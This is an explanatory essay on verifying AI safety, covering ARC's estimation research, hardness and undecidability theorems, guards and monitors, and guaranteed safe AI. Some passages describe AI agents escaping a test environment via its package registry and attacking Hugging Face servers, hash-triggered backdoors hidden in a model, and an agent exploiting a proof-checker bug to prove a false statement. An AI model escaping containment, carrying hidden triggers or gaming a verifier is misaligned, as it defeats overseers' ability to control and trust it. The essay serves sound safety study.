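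Knowing how the system works can make it possible to estimate the failure probability with far fewer runs. Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold, and the conditions are independent on $D$. If each holds with probability one in a million, the probability of a catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. Direct sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs to see one case, while estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million. ARC expects the structure of real networks to be too complicated for people to follow, so it wants an algorithm that takes a formal explanation of the network as input and computes the estimate.

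### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that such an algorithm can always do at least as well as sampling. For every kind of network, there should be an estimator that takes the weights, a short explanation of their structure and a tolerance ε. Its squared error should be at most $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the output, in about the time it takes to run the network $1/\varepsilon^2$ times. Sampling achieves this error on average with the same number of runs. For ε = 0.01, the estimator's error should be at most a hundredth of the output's standard deviation, in about the time of 10,000 runs.

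In this form the conjecture has a trivial solution, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC therefore splits the input into a context $c$ and a random part $x$. The estimator must match sampling over $x$ on average across random contexts. The explanation can be no longer than the weights, up to a constant factor, so it generally can't hold a separate answer for each context.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a word that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has not formally defined. The working rule in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a rough analysis of a network with $n$ yes/no inputs suggests an average output of 0, and the estimator then runs 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1, but a mechanistic estimator returns $100/2^n$ unless the explanation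 gives a reason for the other inputs to behave the same way.

The argument for the principle is that a large enough surprise must have a cause. Suppose a logic circuit with 100 input bits has an average output of 0.49, but a rough analysis predicts 0.5. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. One possible cause is that several gates share inputs, in which case an explanation could describe the resulting correlations. Another is that only ten of the bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation is then just a list of those ten bits. With that list, the estimator can run all 1,024 combinations and get the exact average, while 1,024 random samples would leave a typical error of 1.6 percentage points. This argument is an intuition, not a proof, because nobody has shown that every such cause has a short description.

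ARC also hoped to replace the word "mechanistic" with a formal test. It conjectured that some estimator always beats sampling by a small, logarithmic factor, which would have let researchers search for estimators with that property. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) found such estimators for several problems, including estimating the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. An internal OpenAI model then found a counterexample to a version of the conjecture, which makes the general one very likely false. The researchers verified the counterexample in the proof assistant Lean. Hilton and colleagues consider it only slight evidence against the matching sampling principle itself. They had spent about a person-year on the stronger conjecture and now consider this a mistake, partly because they could have predicted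 that AI systems would soon be able to settle it.

### Cumulant propagation

The principle has succeeded most clearly on networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies ReLU networks with $n$ inputs and $n$ units in every layer. The weights are independent Gaussians with variance $2/n$, a common starting point for training. The task is to compute the mean of each output of a given network when the inputs are independent standard normal variables.

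The method follows the whole distribution of inputs through the network without running any individual input. It describes the distribution at each layer by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means of the units, and the second-order ones are their variances and covariances. Cumulants of order three and above are all zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far the distribution is from one.

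1. Choose the highest order $K$ of cumulants to track.
2. Start with the inputs, which have mean 0 and variance 1. All their other cumulants are 0.
3. At each weight matrix, compute the cumulants of the weighted sums from those of the previous layer. The formula for this is exact.
4. At each ReLU step, replace ReLU with a polynomial that fits it best where a Gaussian with the same mean and variance puts most of its probability. Use the polynomial to compute the cumulants of the units' outputs, up to order $K$.
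5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every layer, and return the means at the output.

A network small enough to check by hand shows where the error comes from. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the outputs of two units whose inputs are independent standard normal variables, and let the next layer compute $\text{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2)$. Each of $h_1$ and $h_2$ has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341, so their difference has mean 0 and variance 0.682. With $K = 2$, the method treats the difference as Gaussian and gets an output mean of

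$$\sqrt{\frac{0.682}{2\pi}} \approx 0.329.$$

The true mean is 0.282. The difference is not Gaussian, because it is exactly 0 in the quarter of cases where both units are inactive. Including the fourth-order cumulant improves the estimate to 0.313.

This error is smaller in wide networks, because each unit adds up many small contributions and their sum is close to Gaussian. If the last unit received the sum of 128 independent differences like this one, the Gaussian estimate would be about 0.04% too high.

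As the network gets wider, the covariance between two different units shrinks, but each unit's variance does not. Cutting off the polynomial in step 4 therefore leaves an error in the variances however wide the network is. Wu and colleagues correct this by also fitting polynomials to powers of ReLU. If $K$ is odd, they also track one number that summarises the cumulants of the next order. With these two corrections, the mean squared error falls in proportion to $1/n^K$ at a fixed depth. In an experiment without them, the error stopped falling as the width grew.

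The number of cumulants grows quickly with $K$, and a layer of 256 units already has about 2.8 million distinct third-order cumulants. When $K$ is at least 3, a compressed representation reduces computation by a factor of about $n$. Wu and colleagues prove that, for fixed-depth networks with polynomial activation functions, the compressed method is faster than sampling by a factor of order $n$ when the target squared error is of order $1/n^2$ or smaller. They believe the proof extends to ReLU.

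The theorem limits the average squared error over random weights, so at most 1% of random networks can have an error more than ten times the root-mean-square error. But the theorem gives no way to tell whether a particular network is one of them.

### Tests at width 256

Wu and colleagues tested the method on ReLU networks with 256 units per layer, using about 17 billion samples to measure the true means. On networks with four hidden layers, the best versions of the method beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they reached the same mean squared error with under 1/100 of the arithmetic operations, according to *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They often took longer to run than sampling, because ARC had not seriously tried to optimise the code for the hardware.

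The method does less well on deeper networks. Its advantage over sampling was around a factor of 1,000 with two hidden layers, but with eight it was worse than sampling once $K$ reached 4. The researchers conjecture that the squared error grows like $(L/n)^K$ for $L$ hidden layers, so a deeper network has to be wider to get the same accuracy.

The test most relevant to safety concerns rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU step with a check of whether a unit's input exceeds 3, which made the mean to be estimated a small probability. They gave their method about as much computation as it takes to run 5,695 samples. Sampling that many times does worse than always guessing zero once the probability is below 1/5,695, or about 0.02%. The method's relative error stayed under 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller, around two in a million, and it beat every alternative they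 tried until the probability was nearly 10,000 times smaller. By comparison, 5,695 tests without a failure would show only that the probability is below about 0.05%, with 95% confidence.

### The 2026 estimation challenge

At the end of May 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and AIcrowd opened a public contest on estimating average outputs, described in ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. Entrants received the weights of random networks and had to predict the mean output of each unit in the last layer within a fixed computing budget, using any method, including sampling. The warm-up networks had eight layers and a width of 256. Phase 1 kept the width but increased the depth to 32 layers, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026).

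At that depth, the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). Several entrants replaced random inputs with a fixed set of directions spread very evenly through the input space. One such entry, skye_nygaard's *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (2026), reports a score 4.2 times better than plain Monte Carlo sampling.

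Another participant, jamesrahenry (2026), describes in *A Technique Census of Phase 1* how far the analytic methods got. A team called Puffi started from cumulant propagation with $K = 3$. Adding a compressed form of the fourth-order cumulants cut the squared error by 77% on 30 test networks. The remaining error was still about eight times that of an evenly spread sampling method on the same networks. Two entries had scored far better than any published technique could explain, but the final rescoring removed them.

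For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep, to give cumulant methods a better chance. One entry, described in *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), averaged two estimates, with a weight of 75% on one from propagated covariances and 25% on one from sampling. It improved on its baseline by about 25% on 100 public networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* offer separate prizes for ideas that improve understanding, and give less credit to heavy use of sampling.

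Phase 1 is evidence against the claim that reading the weights already beats sampling on deep networks. It is weaker evidence about rare failures, because the contest scored ordinary averages, for which sampling works well, and the method of Wu and colleagues had its greatest advantage on small probabilities.

### Trained networks

Random weights are the easy case because no particular combination of units has a special role. Training can make specific high-order cumulants large, and a method that tracks only low-order cumulants will miss them. For example, if a network responds to one exact combination of twenty features, its means and covariances may all look ordinary.

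The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small trained networks, shows that the difficulty appears even at this scale. Some of the networks read a list of numbers and report the position of the second largest. The simplest of these reads two numbers and has ten parameters. The plane of possible inputs divides into a few wedges, and the network's output is linear within each, so the researchers could compute from the weights how far its decision boundary lies from the correct line. They estimated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, which was very close to the measured rate. The calculation took a handful of operations, while sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs. For a network with 32 parameters that reads three numbers, they did roughly as well as sampling by using approximate symmetries in the weights.

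The next network they studied closely takes ten numbers as input, has 432 parameters and is right 95.3% of the time. They worked out the role of five of its 16 hidden units. For instance, one stores the largest number up to the previous step, and another stores how much the latest number raised that maximum. Most of the other units have dense connections that they could not untangle, and the errors in their approximations grew as the features became more complicated. They did not manage to turn this partial understanding into an accuracy estimate that competes with sampling. ARC posed that as an open challenge and said it would consider success on most of the larger AlgZoo networks a major research breakthrough.

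ARC proposes building the explanation during training. A second algorithm would track each update, record any new structure and pass it to the estimator, using about as much compute as the training itself. ARC thinks that analysing only the finished weights would fail in the worst case, because cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so that no efficient analysis of its code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. But ARC has no complete solution for even one non-trivial problem of this type.

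Real inputs add another difficulty, since nobody has a formula for the requests people send to a chatbot. ARC would accept sampling these inputs because it thinks nothing has shaped the world's data to fool testers, whereas training may have shaped the model to look good to them. The estimator would fit a distribution to real inputs, then use the model's weights to compute its average behaviour on that distribution.

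### Estimates and certified bounds

The deterministic certificates for particular networks give bounds that the true value cannot cross, while cumulant propagation gives an estimate that is usually close to the true value but may be above or below it. In the example with two units, $h_2$ is never negative, so subtracting it cannot raise the output. The mean of $\text{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2)$ must therefore be at most 0.399, the mean of $h_1$. The estimates of 0.329 and 0.313 are closer to the true value of 0.282, but have no guaranteed limit on their error.

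For rare events the difference can be enormous. If a catastrophe requires three conditions that each have a probability of one in a million, it can't be more likely than any one of them, so its probability is provably at most $10^{-6}$. Multiplying the three probabilities gives an estimate of $10^{-18}$, which assumes that the conditions are independent. If one hidden cause always triggers all three together, the true probability is $10^{-6}$, a trillion times the estimate. ARC accepts that its heuristic assumptions can fail badly, and argues that whenever they do, a better explanation exists that would correct the estimate, but a tester who doesn't have that explanation can't know that it is missing.

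The difference matters even more if developers train a model to lower its estimated probability of catastrophe, as ARC intends. Training may then find weights for which the estimate is too low, much as the robot planners studied by Bakshi and Bose found plans that their reward model overrated. A small average error over random networks does not prevent this. ARC therefore wants an estimator that stays accurate even when models are trained to lower its estimates. Certified training avoids the problem because it lowers a proved upper bound, though that bound may be too loose to be useful.

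## What the hardness results imply for AI safety

Some researchers conclude from the hardness theorems that nobody will ever be able to verify that an advanced AI system is safe. Their argument has four steps:

1. Deciding whether a system is safe is intractable in general, or even undecidable.
2. Real AI systems are general enough to inherit this difficulty.
3. The worst case matters, because capable or hostile optimisers will reach it.
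4. Therefore no adequate assurance of safety is possible.

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes a version of this argument. It assumes that a capable system can produce any pattern of yes/no answers on a large set of inputs, and that "safe" means no catastrophe on any input. It also assumes that more errors never mean less risk, and that society tolerates less risk as the possible damage grows. It concludes that verifying safety is coNP-complete, which would make it as hard as proving that a 3-SAT formula has no solution, and that the permitted error shrinks towards zero. Developers would then have to limit what their systems can do, accept risks they cannot check, or invent approaches that do not rely on verification.

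The shrinking tolerance comes from a rule in industrial risk analysis. If an accident would kill $N$ people, its yearly frequency $F$ must satisfy $F \cdot N^{\alpha} \le k$, where $k$ and $\alpha \ge 1$ are constants. With $\alpha = 1$ and $k = 0.001$, a system that could kill a million people may do so at most once in a billion years.

One in a billion is extremely demanding, but it is not zero, which matters for the complexity claim. Random testing can support this tolerance if it is a share of inputs from a known distribution. This takes billions of tests, but it works whatever the system's internal complexity. Yao says that the hardness also holds for non-zero tolerances. But the paper defines a system as ε-robustly safe if it avoids catastrophe on every input and on everything within a distance ε of that input. This definition still forbids even one failure, so the hardness result does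 not cover systems that may fail on a small share of inputs.

### Finding a prompt that produces a given output

For a language model, the worst-case input is a prompt. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask whether some text placed before a given question makes a given transformer, the type of network behind current language models, produce a target answer. The text may be no longer than a fixed polynomial in the length of the answer.

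Deciding whether a working prompt exists is NP-complete, even for a single question and a model that always picks its most likely next word. The problem is in NP because a working prompt is short and anyone can check it by running the model on it. The hardness proof converts a 3-SAT formula into a transformer and a task for which a working prompt exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

If the target answer is a dangerous recipe, a tester would like to prove that no prompt produces it. Trying every prompt is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ prompts of 20 tokens. And unless NP equals coNP, some models that never give the recipe have no short proof that they never do.

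Like the hard ReLU networks, these transformers are built to encode a formula, so the theorem does not show that the search is hard on a model trained on ordinary text. Attackers often succeed in practice, as the experiments on prompt injection showed.

### A safety question that no algorithm can answer

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper who reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which ones may run. A program must never perform one forbidden operation, called opening the safe. No algorithm, however long it runs, can apply this rule correctly to every program.

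The proof uses the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given program ever stops. Suppose a checker H always determined this correctly. Someone could then write a program G that takes another program's code and uses H to check whether that program stops when it gets its own code as input. G runs forever if H outputs yes, and stops if H outputs no. When G gets its own code, it stops exactly when H predicts that it won't. H is therefore wrong about G, so no such checker exists.

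Now suppose a gatekeeper could always tell whether a program ever opens the safe. To find out whether a program M stops on an input w, write a new program that does the following:

1. Simulate M on w, without letting M affect anything outside the simulation.
2. If the simulation stops, open the safe.

This program opens the safe exactly when M stops on w, so the gatekeeper's verdict would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Pérez-Acle takes this construction from work by Alfonseca and colleagues.

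Running an unsafe program for long enough always exposes it, but no method can confirm every safe one. Pérez-Acle describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Certifying that program as safe would mean proving Goldbach's conjecture.

The theorem relies on several idealisations. Programs have unlimited time and memory, they can be written in a language that can express any computation, and the gatekeeper must never be wrong or abstain. The forbidden operation is also precisely defined, whereas most real harms are not.

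A real computer with $m$ bits of memory has at most $2^m$ states, so a program running on it alone must eventually stop or repeat itself. Its safety is therefore decidable in principle, but 300 bits already allow about $2 \times 10^{90}$ states, too many to check. A time limit of $T$ steps also makes safety decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program for $T$ steps. However, Pérez-Acle proves that no gatekeeper that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. The proof uses a program that runs the gatekeeper on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicts, which makes the verdict wrong if it arrives before time runs out.

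Such programs are rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of up to 24 instructions, and 1.6% of the programs were unsafe. Among the longest programs, watching the first eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, and watching 32 steps missed 0.2%. Watching 128 steps missed none at any length, excluding programs whose behaviour the analysis could not determine.

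### Agents and output filters

An AI agent typically combines a language model with a computer that runs the programs the model requests. *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) shows that this combination can make safety undecidable even when the model's own behaviour is trivial. Its example is an agent that runs a harmless program on the user's input and, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent ever runs the dangerous program requires predicting whether the harmless one finishes.

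The undecidability proof needs only one of three things to be unlimited: the running time of a tool, the size of the values it returns, or the length of the agent's context. (The undecidability result for networks that run repeatedly on their own output likewise needs numbers of unlimited precision.) If all three have limits, and the tester can recognise a dangerous program when the agent requests it, safety becomes decidable but PSPACE-complete.

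A tester who can only observe the agent's responses may have to try every possible context. If the context holds 20 entries with ten possible values each, Franco and Gershenson's bound is $10^{20} + 19$ queries, which would take about 3,000 years at a billion queries a second. Reading the agent's code may help in particular cases, but the PSPACE result also applies to testers who can read it.

Developers often place a filter, or guard, between a language model and its users. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) ask in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* when a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one. If the model can produce every possible string, a perfect guard exists exactly when the policy is decidable, as a ban on certain phrases is. A ban on programs that would perform a harmful action is undecidable, so any guard that blocks all such programs must also block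 infinitely many harmless outputs.

Real models have a maximum output length, so they can produce only finitely many strings. A perfect guard therefore exists in the form of an enormous list of forbidden outputs. For an undecidable policy, however, no general method can construct this list from the length limit. Amer and colleagues also point out that their theorem sets no minimum on how often a guard makes mistakes in ordinary use, since infinitely many mistakes may all be on strings that nobody ever sees.

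### One program instead of every program

These theorems support the claim that the general problem is intractable or undecidable. They give much weaker support to the claim that the problem is as hard for real systems, because a theorem about all programs does not establish how hard the problem is for any particular one. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, explain that a finite proof can cover infinitely many runs by using an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves.

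Suppose a program starts with the number 0, adds 2 at every step and opens a vault if it ever reaches 7. The number is always even, because it starts even and adding 2 keeps it even. This invariant proves that the program never reaches 7 and so never opens the vault, although no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever do something unsafe. Some safe programs have no proof of safety in a given mathematical theory, but this gives little reason to expect that a program engineers designed with a proof in mind will lack one.

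Yao's assumption about capable systems has a similar weakness. It is about what a network of a certain design could compute, but a tester needs to know how a network with specific weights behaves. For example, a network large enough to encode a difficult formula computes a constant if every weight in its last layer is zero, which makes it easy to verify. It is harder to show that useful networks are also easy to verify. Certified training does this for some image classifiers but makes them less accurate.

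A gatekeeper can also refuse programs that it cannot prove safe. Linux does this for eBPF, which runs small extension programs inside the core of the operating system, so it rejects some harmless ones. Pérez-Acle tested a very crude rule of this kind on all possible toy systems with a few states. The rule accepts only systems that contain no forbidden operation anywhere. It admitted 71.9% of the safe systems with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

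The checker must itself be correct. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Anthropic found a flaw in the Linux eBPF verifier.

Another option is to control actions as they happen. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions if it observes every action and can stop each one. The monitor does not have to predict a program's behavior from its text.

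Such a monitor has to cover every route to the outside. Kang and Kim describe how, in July 2026, agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from an isolated test environment. OpenAI had tested the environment, but the agents got out through its package registry, the only component with even limited internet access. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and ran code on dozens of its production servers.

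### Proofs for 123 software libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a software verification company, announced proofs about 123 open-source libraries. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a news report in Russian, Anthropic's model Claude turned the libraries' fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs, into mathematical specifications. It then proved that 239 entry points, the places where other code calls a library, cannot cause a crash under stated conditions. The proofs cover the compiled machine code, and a separate program called Rocq checked them.

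The work also exposed bugs that years of testing had missed. One bug in an image decoder appears only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory. Claude repaired some of the faulty code and proved the new version correct.

Whether an arbitrary program can crash is undecidable, yet Claude found proofs for a large collection of software that people use. We can't work out a success rate from a list of successes, but the list is strong evidence that real programs need not be as hard to analyze as the general problem. It is weaker evidence about AI systems, because this software is ordinary code, in which programmers usually arranged the steps for reasons they could explain, while nobody chose a neural network's weights one by one.

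The guarantees also apply only to single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors in a simplified model of Linux, and only to the properties and inputs named in each specification.

### From correct code to no harm

A specification can define a memory error exactly because the error happens inside a computer, but harm usually depends on what happens outside it. For example, a mail program with no memory errors can still deliver a blackmail letter, and whether a letter is blackmail depends on its meaning and the people involved.

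Even inside the computer, a proof that code cannot crash does not rule out every failure. Help Net Security describes a flaw in Caliptra, a component that checks whether a chip's software is genuine. The flaw could have let unverified firmware run. Code with this flaw can do the wrong thing without crashing.

Kang and Kim identify four conditions that a safety proof depends on. The program that checks the proof must be correct, and the mathematical theory behind it must be consistent. The specification must express what people mean by safety, and the mathematical model must match the deployed system.

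Recent bugs in the proof assistant Lean show that the first condition can fail. Version 4.32.1 fixed a bug that could make Lean accept an invalid proof, and version 4.34.0 fixed three more. An OpenAI agent had found two ways to use one of these to prove a false statement. Independent checkers can reduce this risk, but they cannot detect whether the specification leaves out something important.

Proofs about separate parts of a system may not be enough either. Franco and Gershenson note that agents that are safe on their own can behave unsafely together. For example, if one agent can only write files and another can only run them, neither can create and run a harmful program alone, but together they can.

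### Whether hardness also stops attackers

If finding a system's worst input is computationally hard, attackers, like testers, have no efficient method for finding it in every system. A failure that nobody can find may never matter unless it is triggered by accident.

A tester who wants to rule out every failure needs a proof that covers all inputs, but an attacker needs to find only one failure. That failure does not have to be the worst one, and the attacker can choose the easiest system to attack. Attackers may also have years to search after testing ends.

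Hidden knowledge can make the difference enormous. Suppose a developer secretly builds a system that misbehaves only if a cryptographic hash of part of the input equals a stored value. A hash is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. The developer knows an input that triggers the misbehaviour, but a tester could search for centuries without finding one. A tester reading the code might notice the comparison and remove it, but it would be much harder to recognise in the weights of a large network.

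A trained model could also react to inputs that testers cannot produce. If it misbehaves only when it sees a genuine digital signature on tomorrow's news, testers cannot include that input today, although it will exist tomorrow.

Franco and Gershenson propose measuring safety by the effort needed to produce a dangerous input. They define the effort for an input as the smallest value, over all programs that produce it, of the program's length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps it takes. A system is safe at level $k$ if every dangerous input requires effort greater than $k$.

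To check level 40 by brute force, a tester would run every program of $\ell$ bits for up to $2^{40-\ell}$ steps, for each length $\ell$ up to 40. There are up to $2^\ell$ programs of each length, so this takes up to $2^{40}$ steps per length and about $4 \times 10^{13}$ steps in total, not counting the work of trying the resulting inputs on the system. An attacker who already knows the right 20-bit program needs only $2^{20}$ steps, or about a million, which is about 40 million times fewer than the tester needs.

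Knowing more about a system can also help defenders find its flaws. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic tested the model Claude Mythos 5 on 21 known logic bugs, which are places where software breaks a rule it should follow. Given only the source code, the model found 11 bugs by reviewing the code and eight by attempting informal correctness proofs. When the researchers also stated the rule, it found 20 and 21, respectively. A system's designers know its intended rules and often have private code and internal records that an outside attacker lacks.

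However, defenders must also fix the failures they find. Anthropic (2026) reports that by 2 November it had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629 of those vulnerabilities, or about 12%. An attacker who finds a vulnerability can use it until it is fixed.

It is therefore plausible that optimisers reach rare failures, and the attack on Hugging Face is a clear example. But this does not follow from the hardness theorems, because hardness makes attack more difficult as well as defence. Which failures an optimiser can reach depends on its knowledge, computing power and access.

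### How much assurance is enough

The step from "no perfect method exists" to "no adequate assurance is possible" also needs a definition of adequate. Amer and colleagues suggest that where a policy is undecidable, its authors should state the error rate they will tolerate, the expected use and the type of adversary. They also give a simple lower bound on expected loss. If a share $\alpha$ of uses comes from adversaries, each obtains a forbidden output with probability $\sigma$, and each such output costs at least $\lambda$, the expected loss per use is at least

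$$\alpha\,\sigma\,\lambda.$$

Suppose one use in 10,000 comes from an adversary, one attack in ten succeeds, and a success costs a million dollars. The expected loss is then at least ten dollars per use, even if the guard makes almost no mistakes with ordinary users. A developer could lower any of these three numbers by restricting access, improving the guard, or keeping the system away from equipment that could cause such expensive damage.

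People may reasonably demand that the probability of a catastrophe society could not recover from be much lower than random testing can support. Yao's argument is strongest here. It supports demanding proofs or tighter restrictions for systems that could cause one, but it does not show that every useful system would fail to meet that demand.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes building AI systems around proofs of this kind. The approach has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a proof that people can audit.

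In an insulin pump controlled by AI, for example, the world model would describe how insulin changes a patient's blood sugar, and the specification might require that blood sugar never fall below a certain level. Before the pump delivered a dose, the verifier would need a proof that the dose would keep blood sugar from falling below that level in every case the model allows. If it found no proof, the pump would use a simpler rule that engineers had already proved safe.

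Requiring a proof of safety for each action avoids the undecidability results because the verifier may reject a safe action that nobody has proved safe. An AI that makes mistakes can still be used to search for proofs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs is an especially good use of language models, since a small, trustworthy checker rejects any invalid proof and makes the model try again.

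Critics focus on the other two components. The pump could satisfy its specification by never delivering insulin, which would leave the patient's blood sugar dangerously high. Many omissions from a specification are harder to notice than that one. Metz, in *Cyber Defence* (2026), points out that designers cannot foresee everything that will go wrong once people start using an application. Amer and colleagues add that strict rules can cause harm by blocking too much, for example if a filter removes a warning that would have revealed a danger.

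The world model may also be wrong. If it leaves out exercise, which lowers blood sugar, a correct proof may approve a dangerous dose. The resulting limit on the guarantee is simple:

$$P(\text{harm}) \;\le\; P(\text{harm while the model holds}) + P(\text{the model fails}).$$

If a proof limits the first term to one in a billion but the model has a 1% chance of failing, the guaranteed bound on the total is only about 1%. A more cautious model can include several possible worlds, as some planners already do, but fewer actions will then be approved. A 2026 article from the University of York argues that a deployed system must keep checking whether its assumptions still hold, for instance when visibility falls or a sensor becomes unreliable. These checks work only for changes the system can detect in time.

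Progress since the proposal has been fastest on the verifier. At the end of 2025, the newsletter *Can we secure AI with formal methods* reported results on VeriBench, a set of 113 tasks that ask a model to write programs in Lean and prove them correct. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model by then, produced code that compiled for only 12.5% of the tasks. In May 2026, *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters) reported that Claude Code wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems on another benchmark, CLEVER, although the benchmark's own criterion accepted 81.3%. These figures come from different benchmarks, so they do not measure the rate of improvement, but the proofs for 123 libraries show that the methods now work on software outside benchmarks.

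Companies are also investing in this work. Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor who co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI proposal, co-founded the startup &Truth to verify software with AI. Metz reports that such companies hope to do in hours or days work that takes human experts years. According to Metz, training AI to verify software is much harder than training it to prove mathematical theorems, because software is messier and someone must first specify how it should behave.

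The library proofs also needed a world model, but it described only a processor and a simplified operating system. Engineers designed both and can write down many of their rules exactly. Nobody has a comparable set of rules for how a patient's body reacts to every dose, or how millions of people respond to a chatbot's advice.
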